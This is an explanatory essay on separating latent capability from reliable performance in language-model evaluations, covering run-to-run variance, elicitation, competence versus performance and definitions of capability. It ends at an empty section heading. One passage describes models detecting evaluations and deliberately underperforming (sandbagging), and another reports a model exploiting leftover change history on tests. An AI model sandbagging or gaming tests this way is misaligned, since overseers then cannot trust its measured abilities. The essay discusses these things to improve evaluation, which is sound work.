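# Separating latent capability from reliable performance when evaluating language models

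## What a mixed record of success and failure can mean

Evaluators test large language models by giving them tasks and counting the successes. The count reflects two different properties. Capability is what a model can do under some suitable conditions, whether or not it does so in a given test. Reliability is how dependably it succeeds when given the same task, or an equivalent one, again. Evaluators directly observe only performance, meaning the model's results under one set of test conditions. They must infer capability or reliability from it, much as cognitive scientists must infer a person's competence from what the person says and does.

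In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model a small web-server program with one security flaw and asks it to find the flaw and write a working attack that exploits it. The evaluator repeats the test ten times with the same instructions, and the model succeeds three times. The model appears able to do the task, but too unreliable to count on. The evaluator can conclude little else from the result, because very different models in very different tests could all succeed three times out of ten.

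### Why identical attempts differ

An attempt is one complete run at a task, from the instruction to the graded result. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a trivial early difference can grow.

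Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced one such case. They twice asked Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote that it would "search for" the relevant code in one run and "check" the source in the other. In the first, it looked only inside a file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

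Both runs used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most likely token. Even so, its output varies between runs, because computers round off their arithmetic and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that results varied from run to run at temperature zero.

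Tools add more variation. Many tests now evaluate agents, which are models that run commands, read files or search the web. The software that gives an agent tools, memory and repeated turns is called a scaffold. A command may time out on one attempt and finish on the next, or a search may return different pages. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it did not measure the effect formally.

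Because so much chance is involved, it is natural to consider the success probability, which is the chance that one attempt by a fixed model in a fixed setup solves a given task. The setup includes the scaffold, the prompt, the grading rule and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat this probability as a fixed number that the evaluator generally does not know. The outcome can vary between attempts while the probability stays the same, as with tosses of a biased coin.

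Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success probability. If that probability is 30%, the chance of exactly three successes in ten independent attempts is about 27%. But the chance is still roughly one in eight if the probability is 15% or 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts runs from about 7% to 65%.

The measured rate also depends on how the model is tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about tests for harmful outputs, where changing the scoring rule or the prompting method changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

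### Four explanations of three out of ten

The simplest explanation is that the model has the same chance of success, about 30%, on every attempt. It sometimes finds the right approach and sometimes goes off track, as in the Django case. If so, a hundred more attempts under the same conditions should yield between 21 and 39 successes, with no pattern to when they occur, and the failed attempts should closely resemble the successful ones.

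A steady overall success rate can also come from a "task" that is really a mixture of easy and hard variants. Suppose the test software plants the security flaw in a new spot at the start of each attempt, and the model always finds it in three spots out of ten and never in the other seven. If the software picks the spot at random each time, the pooled record follows the same coin-toss statistics as before, and counting successes over more attempts won't distinguish the two situations. Milletarì and Kundu give a milder example, in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task comes up three times as often, the average is 35%, which matches neither task's success rate.

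Repeating each variant unchanged separates the two explanations. Under the steady-chance explanation, every variant succeeds about 30% of the time, give or take sampling noise. Under the mixture, the success rates cluster near 0% and 100%. With success probability p and N attempts per variant, chance alone gives the observed rates a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.3 and twenty attempts, the standard deviation is about ten percentage points, and a spread well beyond that is evidence of real differences between variants. NIST, the American standards institute, has used statistical models to make this kind of distinction for 22 language models on three benchmarks.

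The variants may be rewordings of one question that a person would find equally difficult. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore separately counts the questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and those it answers correctly in all of them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) sorts questions into "absent" (no tested wording works), "brittle" (some do) and "reliable" (all do). Two models with the same average score can have very different proportions of each. If a model always succeeds on some recognisable variants, users can learn to send it only those, which they can't do if it has a 30% chance of success on every variant.

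A third possibility is that the test setup holds the model back. The model might have found the flaw in nine attempts out of ten if the machine had not run out of memory in six of them. Anthropic's engineers saw a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Under strict memory and processor limits, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Without the limits, that figure fell to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, with the same model and scaffold. Faulty graders can lower scores even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score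 was 95%.

An evaluator who suspects a problem with the setup should begin by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A failure in which the model never looked at the right file is different from one in which the machine stopped halfway through a valid attack. Running a known correct answer, called a reference solution, through the same grader shows whether the task can be solved. The evaluator can then change one part of the setup at a time and see how the score changes.

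This last step overlaps with elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists elicitation techniques that include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and improved scaffolds. Further training can also help. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would reach with better elicitation.

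More generous conditions can change a test as well as repair it. On Terminal-Bench, raising the limits to about three times the recommended level mostly stopped spurious crashes. Beyond that level, the success rate climbed faster than the crash rate fell, because the agent could install large software packages and use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. Whether to call the extra successes a hidden capability or a result on an easier test is partly a matter of definition, so it makes sense to report the conditions along with the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that a capability claim that omits the elicitation used amounts to a claim about a testing configuration.

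Finally, the model may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Union's code for developers of the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has a glossary definition of deception that covers a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs. Such detection already happens. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

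Repeating the test is almost useless for telling deliberate failure from chance. A model that chose to fail at random seven times in ten would leave the same record as one that failed that often by chance. Kaur explains more generally that if a single strategic policy governs everything the model does once it infers that it is being tested, that policy shapes every result, so collecting more results cannot get around it. A success rate that changed with the model's apparent circumstances while the difficulty stayed the same would be more informative. If the model found the flaw nine times in ten when the request looked like ordinary work, but three times in ten when it looked like a safety test, neither chance nor a memory limit would explain the difference. A transcript in which the model located the flaw and then submitted something else would be even stronger evidence of deliberate failure.

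A mixed record can have several of these causes at once, so an evaluator who finds one has not ruled out the others. For instance, a memory limit may stop only the attempts on hard variants.

### Two errors and what they cost

One way to misread a mixed record is to credit the model with an ability it lacks. On ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing gets three or more right nearly half the time. A working attack on a web server is much harder to produce by luck, but the model may have seen the answer in its training data or found it in the test environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of changes left over from earlier attempts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also warns that a test can record a success that the capability in question did not produce.

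The opposite error is to miss an ability that is present, and even an unbroken run of failures is weak evidence that the ability is absent. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Kaur calculates that if the true rate is 1%, an evaluator needs 299 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Both figures assume favourable conditions, in which the setup works and the model makes a real attempt each time.

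How much a single success proves depends on the question. Suppose we ask whether the model can produce a given output at all, under any elicitation, and the test procedure raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Kaur calculates that a reproduced success then multiplies the odds in favour of the ability by twenty, while a run of failures barely changes the odds if the behaviour is rare. Suppose instead we ask whether a model produces harmful outputs on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the higher rate predicts about five harmful outputs and the lower rate between two and three. Observing exactly one is therefore evidence for the lower rate, and observing none is stronger evidence for it.

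People who check models for dangerous abilities mostly ask the first question, and for them missing an ability is the more serious mistake. An attacker could run the model from the invented case ten times, discard the failures, and have a 97% chance of at least one working attack. Pass@k, a common score for repeated attempts, uses the same calculation. Overestimating a model's abilities also delays releases and leads to unneeded restrictions, but developers can lift a restriction later.

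This asymmetry explains why the rules for such tests emphasise elicitation so heavily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European code as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise underestimation and match the capabilities of likely misusers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating measured scores as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them. Even so, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

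A company that wants the same model to check its own programs before release has the reverse problem, because every flaw the model misses stays in the product. Even a model that finds 90% of flaws has only a 35% chance of catching every flaw in ten programs with one flaw each. The stricter score pass^k measures this kind of unbroken success. For this company, mistaking occasional success for reliability is the worse mistake, since rejecting a model that would have been good enough loses it little more than a useful tool.

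Small tests can lead evaluators into the serious mistake of treating an unreliable model as reliable. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts will pass all three attempts in a three-attempt test 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports this pattern in a small Google model, whose estimated failure rate began near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of repeats. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also cautions that a prompt with no failures in a few samples may still have a real chance of failing.

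Whether occasional success is enough depends on whether someone can recognise a failure and discard it before it does harm, not simply on whether the use is dangerous or commercial. An attacker gains little from retries if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm. A programmer whose automatic tests catch every bad answer can be content with a model that succeeds three times in ten, as long as attempts are cheap.

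## Failed grammar tests and the distinction between competence and performance

Linguists faced the problem of inconsistent success long before language model researchers did. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" and, a minute later, correctly say "swam". In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky gave linguists their standard terms: competence for a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance for the actual use of language, which also depends on memory, attention and chance slips. Chomsky wanted a theory of grammar to describe competence, so an occasional "swimmed" was not evidence against such a theory.

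Nested sentences are a harder test of the distinction because people regularly fail on them. "The mouse that the cat bit died" is awkward but clear. Most readers lose track when one more clause is added, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." The longer sentence needs no new rule, since the rule that attaches "that the cat bit" to the mouse also attaches "that the dog chased" to the cat. But the reader has to hold three nouns in memory before reaching the first verb, then pair nouns and verbs from the inside out: the dog chased, the cat bit, the mouse died.

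Linguists blame memory for the error because a patient reader with extra time or a pencil and paper can work out who bit whom. These aids wouldn't help if human grammar simply forbade nesting beyond a certain depth, a rival explanation that *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) mentions but considers naive.

### Fair tests for people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers to consider the same kind of explanation when machines fail. He took research on infants and animals as his model. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating object to fall. When they handle toys, their poor control of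 their hands hides this expectation.

Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure.

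Firestone proposed three ways to compare people and machines more fairly, all based on studies of image recognition. One is to give the machine human limits. Software may mistake a cat for a dog because of changes in the image that people can't see. When researchers looked for changes that would still fool the software through a simulated human retina, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.

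Another way to compare people and machines fairly is to give people the machine's limits. Some software labels a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that it must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison between people and software sometimes requires different test materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Software seemed to get worse gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit the software, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

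### The dispute over nested sentences

Language researchers soon had a similar dispute over sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one subject and verb (man, holds) come between another subject and its verb (keys, are). To test a model, researchers feed it the sentence up to a verb and compare the probabilities it gives to the singular and plural forms of that verb. The model passes if it gives the correct form the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

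Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested subject-verb agreement in four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". Without a phrase like "near the cabinets", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds"). With one, all four did worse than chance on that verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, as in the example. They still beat chance on the outer verb ("are"), although it is further from its subject, so distance alone couldn't explain the errors.

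The human results came from an earlier experiment with Italian sentences, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). Each of 61 psychology students read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second. A third of the sentences contained a verb that disagreed with its subject in number, and the students had to spot these errors. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, they did better than chance, but only just (p = 0.028). An older type of language model did worse than chance on the same construction.

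The team could explain why the older model failed. Only a handful of its 1,300 internal units kept track of singular or plural across a long stretch of text. In tests of 20 such models, removing the two most important units pushed average accuracy below chance on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb. In a nested sentence, the outer subject occupied the few units that tracked number, so the model had no reliable way to keep track of the inner subject. It then tended to give the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which is why it did worse than chance.

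This looks much like a memory limit, and Lakretz and colleagues considered whether their model might handle one long-range connection and people two, with both failing beyond that. They doubted that the model and people were so similar, because the model used different mechanisms for long and short connections. They argued that a truly recursive system would presumably process each level in the same way.

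The test conditions also differed. The students practiced on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions and learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. GPT-2 received each test sentence with no practice. Andrew Lampinen pointed out this difference in a 2023 reply to a 2022 paper by Lakretz's group. He put a few examples into the prompt before the test sentence to match the human subjects' preparation. Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

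Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The models could therefore apply the grammar without further training, though the examples may have taught them a shortcut that works only on this task. The students may also have learned a shortcut, since they had hundreds of corrected trials to learn from. The re-test does undermine the claim that people have a grammatical ability that models lack. The earlier finding still holds for GPT-2 without examples, but only as a narrower claim about performance.

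Later experiments have used fairer conditions from the start. In a September 2025 study described in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, Liu and colleagues gave 372 people and several language models the same task of inferring from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both groups tended to delete complete grammatical units.

Newer models still have trouble with deep nesting unless they can work through it in writing. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences described ordinary events, and the rest had the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. From three clauses onward, the models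 did better on the ordinary sentences, which suggests that they relied partly on what usually happens, not just on grammar.

The team then enabled the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Claude's accuracy on questions about unlikely sentences with six clauses rose from 43% to 92% for the easiest questions and from 16% to 61% for the hardest.

Earlier that year, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* had argued that current models show no meaningful gap between competence and performance, since there was no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle nested sentences. A reasoning mode supplies something close to both, and it changed Claude's results a great deal. But on some medium-difficulty questions about sentences with a single nested clause, Claude's accuracy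 fell from 95% to 83%.

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people, whose accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 83% with one clause to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four. Only three people saw each sentence, so the rise may well be noise.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

The test of GPT-2 did not involve asking the model questions. Once chatbots became common, many researchers began to ask models directly whether a sentence was grammatical, and some concluded from poor answers that the models had a poor grasp of language. Hu and Levy (2023) objected in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that to answer correctly, a model must both distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and report that distinction.

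In one of Hu and Levy's illustrations, a researcher gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The researcher can also quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways. Across four experiments on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, reading the probabilities directly generally gave results at least as good as asking. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy suggested that this could be the basis of a competence–performance distinction for language models, in which sentence probabilities correspond to competence and answers to prompts correspond to performance.

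*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) extended the idea beyond grammar. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Reducing such demands is different from making the test easier. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas a word problem adds a demand on reading.

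They compared asking a model for a judgement with reading its probabilities, and free answers with a choice between fixed options. The second comparison shows how a mixed record can arise. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and each of seven wrong answers 10%. When it answers freely, it is right three times in ten, which is too rarely for a user who needs to depend on its answers. But when a researcher compares the right answer's probability with that of any one wrong answer, the right answer's is always higher, which shows that the model consistently prefers it.

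Hu and Frank expected these demands to hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more. For tests with right and wrong answers, they measured the gap in log odds. If a is the accuracy on the less demanding test and b the accuracy on the more demanding one, the gap is

ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)].

Accuracies of 90% and 60% give a log-odds gap of about 1.8. Accuracies of 99% and 95% give a gap of about 1.7, because near the top of the scale a few percentage points represent a large change in the odds. The gap therefore doesn't shrink just because a strong model scores close to 100% on both tests.

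Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The gap between the more and less demanding test methods generally narrowed as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar. It was not significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in the Pythia model family the gap hardly changed with size. They also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training. On both tasks, the less demanding method showed good results earlier. An ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that failed because the test was too demanding.

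Probabilities also have drawbacks as a measure of grammar. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong but fairly likely, because people make that mistake, while the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog is correct but very unlikely. Researchers reduce the problem by comparing two sentences that differ in a single word, but this shows only which of the two the model rates as more probable. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang found that the probabilities from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical nested sentences from ungrammatical ones but did not reproduce people's categorical judgements. Companies also often restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI removed access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

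Some researchers look inside the network instead. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of similar sentences with diagnostic probing, which uses a simple classifier to test whether a property, such as grammaticality, can be read from a model's internal activity. They treated what the activity encodes as competence and concluded that even directly measured probabilities may be a poor measure of it. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved performance but changed competence little. Competence and performance were both better for the form of sentences than for their meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also found that models encode syntax and meaning differently across layers, and that the two signals can be partly separated.

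A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Lakretz's team had stronger evidence that the model used the units carrying grammatical number, because removing them made the model's grammar worse.

### Two biases against machines

In a paper finalised in December 2025, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They leave knowledge out of the definition to avoid the charge that they are treating models as people. They complain that researchers readily use the distinction between competence and performance to discount a model's successes, which may come from memorised answers, but seldom use it to question failures. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the resulting error of assuming that a model which fails a test of an ability must lack that ability.

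Millière and Rathkopf describe two things besides task demands that can make a competent model fail. One is limited computation. They cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to buy larger jars. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". It wrote nothing between rounds, so written reasoning can't explain the improvement. Agents that fail security tests on a small token budget may also be failing because of limited computation rather than a lack of competence.

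The other cause is interference within the network. Researchers have studied small networks that learn arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. These networks first memorise answers and later develop a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfere with this method, so a network can contain the correct method and still fail on new problems.

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a person, even when it succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf say that competence depends on how general the method is. A model with a general method for addition is competent even if no person adds that way, but a model that looks up sums in a huge memorised table is not, because it fails on sums outside the table. Lakretz's doubts about the older model still partly hold. Using two mechanisms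 where people may use one does not by itself show a lack of competence, but it matters if it prevents the model from handling deeper nesting.

### Can a failure ever count against competence?

Critics can reply that this reasoning makes any claim of competence impossible to refute. A defender can always blame a failure on some feature of the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the lack of examples. If that is fixed and the model still fails, the defender can blame something else. By the same reasoning, someone could claim that GPT-2 has mastered medicine but has not yet been tested in the right way.

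Blaming a failure on the test is a factual claim that needs evidence beyond the failure itself. Millière and Rathkopf require that the supposed obstacle make performance worse and that it be conceptually separate from the ability under test. Memory limits meet these conditions as an explanation for people's trouble with nested sentences, because psychologists can measure those limits in tasks that involve no grammar. Lampinen's explanation also had independent support. The human subjects' training was on record before he re-tested the models, and the models' results improved once he gave them comparable help.

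Hu and Frank's prediction could have been wrong. If small models had lacked the abilities being tested, they would have done equally badly on both versions of each test. The statistics supported the prediction in three of the four areas.

Some failures are hard to explain except as a lack of ability. Firestone describes a study in which researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone checked whether any of his three proposals could otherwise explain the networks' failure. Human limits couldn't explain why people did better. The networks and the people had the same two answers to choose from, and nothing about the shapes obviously favoured people, since even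 ducklings can manage similar tasks. He concluded that these networks probably lacked the ability, while allowing that a better test might one day show otherwise. Such a conclusion is always provisional, but ruling out other explanations makes it more secure.

Removing an obstacle can also give away part of the answer. A multiple-choice question, for example, shows the model the correct answer among the options. One way to check is to give the same help to a version of the model from very early in training. If that version also succeeds, the success probably comes from the help.

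The condition of conceptual separation is harder to apply, because experiments can't settle it. Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on letter puzzles, such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting is an auxiliary demand. But a critic could say that general reasoning by analogy involves applying a familiar relation to an unfamiliar order, and that tracking positions is part of it. Both sides can accept every test result and still disagree about what the ability includes. Researchers can avoid some of this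 argument by stating before the test which skills belong to the ability.

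## When a correct answer counts as evidence of ability

A model may fail at a task it is able to do, and it can also answer correctly without having the ability, through a lucky guess or in other ways. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed a definition of capability, adapted from a long debate about what it means to say that a person can do something. Their definition separates the successes that count as evidence of ability from those that don't.

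### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict on one vase is weak evidence that he can, because he could have guessed. An account of capability should therefore treat more reliable success, over a range of vases, as stronger evidence. For language models, they imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any answer that a real model gives, but hardly any claim that it is able to do something would be true.

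An account of ability should also separate having an ability from showing it, which is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. For example, someone who can spot forgeries still has that ability when poor light makes them miss one.

The third requirement is that success is not a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and remembered their labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he is reliably right without detecting forgeries.

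What Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox definition meets the first two requirements, and they think most machine-learning researchers use it. Under this definition, a model is able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the temperature, the scaffold and any content filter. The model itself is only the trained network, though they admit that this boundary is largely a convention. They reject the definition because, under it, Kevin counts as able to detect forgeries when he is only remembering labels.

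Their own definition adds a condition. They count a model as able to do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task. They call this aiming "trying", without suggesting that the model has intentions.

### How to tell whether a model is trying

Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If it is, changes that matter to the task should change the output, and other changes should not.

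Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If both hold, addition is a good explanation of the output. This can be true even when the answers are wrong. A model that is always one too low would answer 56 to the original question, 57 when 23 becomes 24, and 56 to the reworded question. Addition still explains these answers, apart from the constant error.

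Suppose a prompt asks for 23 + 34 but begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model answers 57, but it would give the same answer if 23 were changed to 24, so it isn't adding. Repeating the number in the instruction explains the output better, and the evaluator can check this by changing that number. If the instruction instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will then probably change the answer, even though the sum stays the same.

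The test has limits, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. It can't separate two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. In a task such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so the evaluator can make few irrelevant changes. The best explanation may also depend on what happens inside the network. And because outputs vary from run to run, an evaluator testing long outputs, such as computer programs, has to compare what they do rather than how they are worded.

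### Three successes in ten

The invented model from earlier found and exploited a security flaw in three attempts out of ten. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator first discards every output that was not directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance. If the model spent the seven failed attempts writing a general review of the code, only the three successes remain. That is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three attempts one time in eight. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution about ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs.

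If the model was trying all ten times, the verdict depends on whether 30% counts as "reliably". Harding and Sharadin give no figure, noting only that the threshold depends on the capability and that, for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. Theories of human ability leave a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Romy Jaster's theory, which requires success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Three successes in ten are enough to make someone an excellent baseball hitter, but not enough to say that a pilot can land a plane.

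Anyone making a claim about a model's ability therefore has to choose the threshold, preferably before the test. A regulator worried about attackers and a company that wants its code checked could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it "can" find security flaws. Reporting the success rate alongside the conclusion avoids much of this confusion.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) treats how often a model succeeds as secondary, on the grounds that whether a capability exists at all is logically the prior question. This is reasonable when asking whether any model of a certain kind can do something, because one clear demonstration is enough. But coincidence is harder to rule out when there are fewer successes.

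"Reliably" also means across a range of different inputs. Even ten successes in ten attempts on one web-server program would show only that the model can exploit that program, because every attempt uses the same input. A claim about web servers in general would require testing many programs.

If better background conditions, such as extra memory, raise the model's success rate from three in ten to nine in ten, the model has the ability by this definition, and it had the ability during the first test too. Harding and Sharadin distinguish this general ability from ability in a particular deployment, where the evaluator holds fixed whatever the user can't change. For a customer who can't add memory, the success rate is still three in ten.

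The definition is less clear about retries. Suppose software reruns the model and keeps any attack that works. If that software counts as a background condition, the unreliable model counts as reliable. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very complex scaffolding as part of a new model, but they don't specify how complex it must be. The claim is clearer if the evaluator attributes the higher success rate to the model and the retry software together.

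Harding and Sharadin's definition also helps explain why changing a prompt improves a model's results. They suggest that worked examples in the prompt mainly get a model to try the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. An evaluator could check this by counting tries and successes separately before and after each change.

### Prompts that contain the answer

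Since the prompt is a background condition, "some set of conditions" might seem to include prompts that give the answer away. An evaluator could write a short program that adds each pair of numbers and puts the sum in the prompt, telling the model to output 57 for one pair, 81 for the next, and so on. The model would be right every time, so under the orthodox definition it would count as able to add.

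Harding and Sharadin's definition rules this out, as long as the evaluator changes the finished prompt. Changing 23 to 24 while leaving the 57 in place exposes the copying. If the evaluator instead gives the new pair to the program, the program inserts 58 and the model's answer changes just as it would if the model were adding, so copying would pass both parts of the test. Harding and Sharadin do change the input that the model receives, but they allow only inputs that the model could encounter in use. In a product where the program writes every prompt, the sum in the prompt would always be correct, so the restricted test couldn't expose the copying. The evaluator could then claim only that the model gives correct sums in that product.

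Help in real tests is usually less complete. Suppose a prompt tells the security model that the flaw is in the login code, and its success rate rises to nine in ten. The evaluator can then move the flaw elsewhere and keep the hint. If the model still finds the flaw, it was searching the code for itself. If it looks only at the login code and gives up, the original successes support the narrower claim that it can write an attack once told where the flaw is.

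### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin give two real cases in which a model succeeded on a test without the ability the test was supposed to measure. One involves natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an early Google language model, scored well on the standard tests. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple rules of thumb could largely explain its scores. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, so that "the lawyer thanked the judge" would follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer". When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

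A model can also answer correctly because it has memorised the answer. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on causal reasoning, in part with a well-known public dataset of paired quantities, where the task is to tell which quantity affects the other. They found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the dataset, so its correct answers were poor evidence of whether it could work out causes. Testing that ability requires questions the model has not seen.

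Many companies keep their training data secret, so evaluators often have to look for memorisation indirectly. They can give the model part of a test item and see whether it reproduces the rest. They can also reword the questions, though Harding and Sharadin accept that it is unclear how much rewording is enough.

A memorised answer can be evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, because his memory would then give him the right answer for any vase. An auctioneer who handled only vases Kevin had already seen could also safely employ him. A memorised answer misleads the evaluator when the real task includes cases the model has not memorised.

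### Correct definitions and wrong examples

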